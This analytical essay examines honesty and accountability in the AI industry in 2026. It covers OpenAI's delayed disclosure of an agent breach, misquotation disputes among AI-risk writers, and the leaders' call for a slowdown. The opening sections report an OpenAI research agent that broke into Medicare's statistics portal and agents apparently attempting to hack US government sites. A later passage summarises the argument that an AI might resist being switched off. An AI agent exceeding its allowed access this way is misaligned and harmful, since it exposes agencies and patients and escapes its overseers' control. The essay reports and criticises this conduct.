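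Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get private data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model.

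OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. It waited another 29 days before it told anyone in Australia. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, and offered a briefing.

Agency staff found the email about 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm that the portal had a weakness. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived, which was 92 days after the breach. For 83 of those days, only OpenAI could have raised the alarm.

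The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). This seems right for the 29 days, since the company already had the incident on file. It may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but a short warning in August would have let the agency protect the portal while the checks continued. The government was responsible for the final nine days of delay, which makes it harder to argue that the government was careful and only the company was careless.

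Companies' own reports can miss some of what their AI agents do, as an American case shows. According to Huamani and Burke (2026) in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. The same day, Transluce, an independent research lab, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also attempted a crude, unsuccessful hack of an Education Department website. Transluce found further activity aimed at other federal agencies and at websites in five states, though it could not clearly trace some of this activity to OpenAI.

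These records show that governments depended on OpenAI's account of its own conduct, which came late in one case and was incomplete in another. It is less certain that this was corrupt. Officials may have had to rely on the company because nobody else had its records, though they could have required access to those records or set a deadline for reporting incidents. Some plausibly preferred not to, because making rules takes more effort than accepting a reassuring report.

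Amodei's plan for resident evaluators would help only if companies could not choose or dismiss the evaluators at will. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that such audits would remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle and publish their commitments.

### Telling voters about AI

Candidates in the 2026 American elections had a reason to tell voters what they wanted to hear about AI, but choosing a popular subject, such as jobs or children's safety, is a normal part of politics.

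Pandering would require more, such as a candidate who promised voters both cheap AI services and no new data centres, or who told industry donors the opposite of what she told parents. The charge is unsupported without a documented case, though comparing particular candidates' speeches with their remarks to donors could reveal one.

People who worry about extinction have also studied which messages appeal to audiences. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

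A campaigner who follows this advice risks a mild form of pandering. She may talk to parents about chatbots to win their support, though she herself wants a law because she fears everyone will die. If the law would also protect children, she has told the parents something true and useful, but if it would do nothing for children, she has used their worry to get something else. Trippenbach and colleagues, to their credit, published their reasoning openly, and there is no evidence that they would recommend using parents' worry in this way.

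Häggström has also changed his message. He used to stress the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He still thinks that argument is valid, but he now prefers to tell people that they and their families could die within years, because talk of distant generations may make the danger sound less urgent. That is a better reason than popularity, and since he believes both claims, he is choosing between two honest arguments.

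### Misreporting the other side

Häggström gives an example of what he considers false witness, a charge that requires a statement and a record that contradicts it. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said he thought machines much smarter than people were a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He added, in the same sentence, that these problems were happening now and that people needed to confront them urgently. Häggström alleges that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI safety movement, left out the second half when they quoted the sentence in a 2024 paper, and he calls the cut malicious.

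The paper's readers would have needed the omitted half of the quotation to judge whether Hinton was neglecting present harms. Writers often shorten quotations, and the half that remained was accurate, but if Häggström describes the cut correctly, Gebru and Torres took less care than their readers could expect. He calls the cut "malicious", which is plausible, but a missing clause cannot establish malice.

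In a second case, which is easier to check, Grba criticises Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, arguing that there is no reason to think software with a fixed goal could, without human help, define domination and make it its "ultimate purpose". Bostrom's argument does not require domination to be the software's purpose. As Häggström summarises it, an AI might gather resources and resist being switched off as steps towards almost any goal, even making paperclips. Grba himself draws a similar distinction when he says that the computer scientist Stuart Russell's worries do not depend on a will to power.

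Grba misreports Bostrom's argument, so a reader of his paper could reject the argument without having encountered it. This does not show corruption, because Grba was covering science fiction, religion, business and philosophy in one short overview and may have compressed too much. It would be more serious if he repeated the claim after someone had corrected him.

Both examples come from critics of extinction talk, but this may reflect the available evidence more than any difference in honesty. Anyone can check a published quotation against the original, but few outsiders can see the internal records needed to check a company's public statements. Transluce's findings added to what OpenAI had disclosed about its agents but did not contradict it, so a charge of false witness against the company is unsupported.

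### Warning of catastrophe while building the technology

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies kept building more powerful systems. Häggström wrote a year later that these leaders paid "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

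The leaders' main defence is that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because less careful people would take their place. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which a firm shows that it can be careful and still succeed, so that others have to compete on safety. He also writes that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit".

If the defence is true, these leaders resemble the resident who votes for a levy but does not pay for the whole clean-up herself. She is not a hypocrite, and neither is a company that keeps building AI while campaigning for rules that would bind everyone. Amodei has called for such rules. Altman has said he would welcome a federal framework and that his company does not need to wait for one before improving safety.

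But companies that use this defence sometimes overstate it. It justifies keeping up with rivals, but not getting as far ahead of them as possible. A company with a four-month lead could spend nearly four extra months on safety tests and still release its model first. Every company can also use the defence at the same time, each citing the others as its reason to hurry. For years, the rivals that American companies feared included one another. The four largest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, which showed that at least their public positions could change quickly.

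Amodei argues that slowing down a little now would give up little strategic advantage. The same may have been true in earlier years, when he was defending a faster pace. He says his view changed because AI began to advance drastically faster in about the summer of 2026. That is a reasonable answer if the danger grew while the strategic loss from slowing down stayed the same, but it would be less convincing if that loss had always been small and he had never tried to find out.

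When the leaders called for a slowdown, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Huamani and Chan report that OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it worked on safety. A share sale can pay for safety research, but it also brings in shareholders who expect growth. OpenAI's delay does not prove much about its sincerity, since a company can also have financial reasons for waiting.

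It is therefore plausible that the companies are hypocritical, but this has not been shown. Most of the evidence that would settle the question is private, including whether they lobby against the rules they praise, how much they spend on safety when it delays a product, and what their leaders tell investors. For example, a leader who warned the public of extinction but told investors that the danger was negligible would clearly be a hypocrite.

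The joint slowdown also shows how a sincere proposal could turn into a shadow solution. Amodei wants the US government to exempt safety talks between companies from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make certain agreements. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind such a waiver. Gomez has his own interest, since his company would have to follow limits set by larger rivals, but he could still be right. If the agreed limits held back newcomers and barely affected the leaders, while the leaders presented them as protection for humanity, the limits would be what Gardiner calls a shadow solution. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) shows that the apparent consensus was under strain within days.

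The companies could also face lawsuits from opposite sides. If they slowed down together without a waiver, their customers could sue them for making an illegal agreement. This risk gives some support to the defence from competition, since a company that would lose too much by slowing down alone may also be afraid to slow down with others. If the companies kept going, opponents of AI could ask a court to stop the most advanced work and quote the leaders' own warnings in support.

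A lawsuit could quote those warnings to argue that someone who believes his product might kill everyone should not be making it, and many people would find that persuasive. But quoting a warning does not show that the speaker was insincere, and a court could accept the whole complaint without deciding whether he was.

Such a suit could also discourage leaders from warning the public. If plaintiffs can use a leader's warnings against him, his lawyers will advise him to stop giving them. He would then look less like a hypocrite, but the danger would remain and the public would know less about it.
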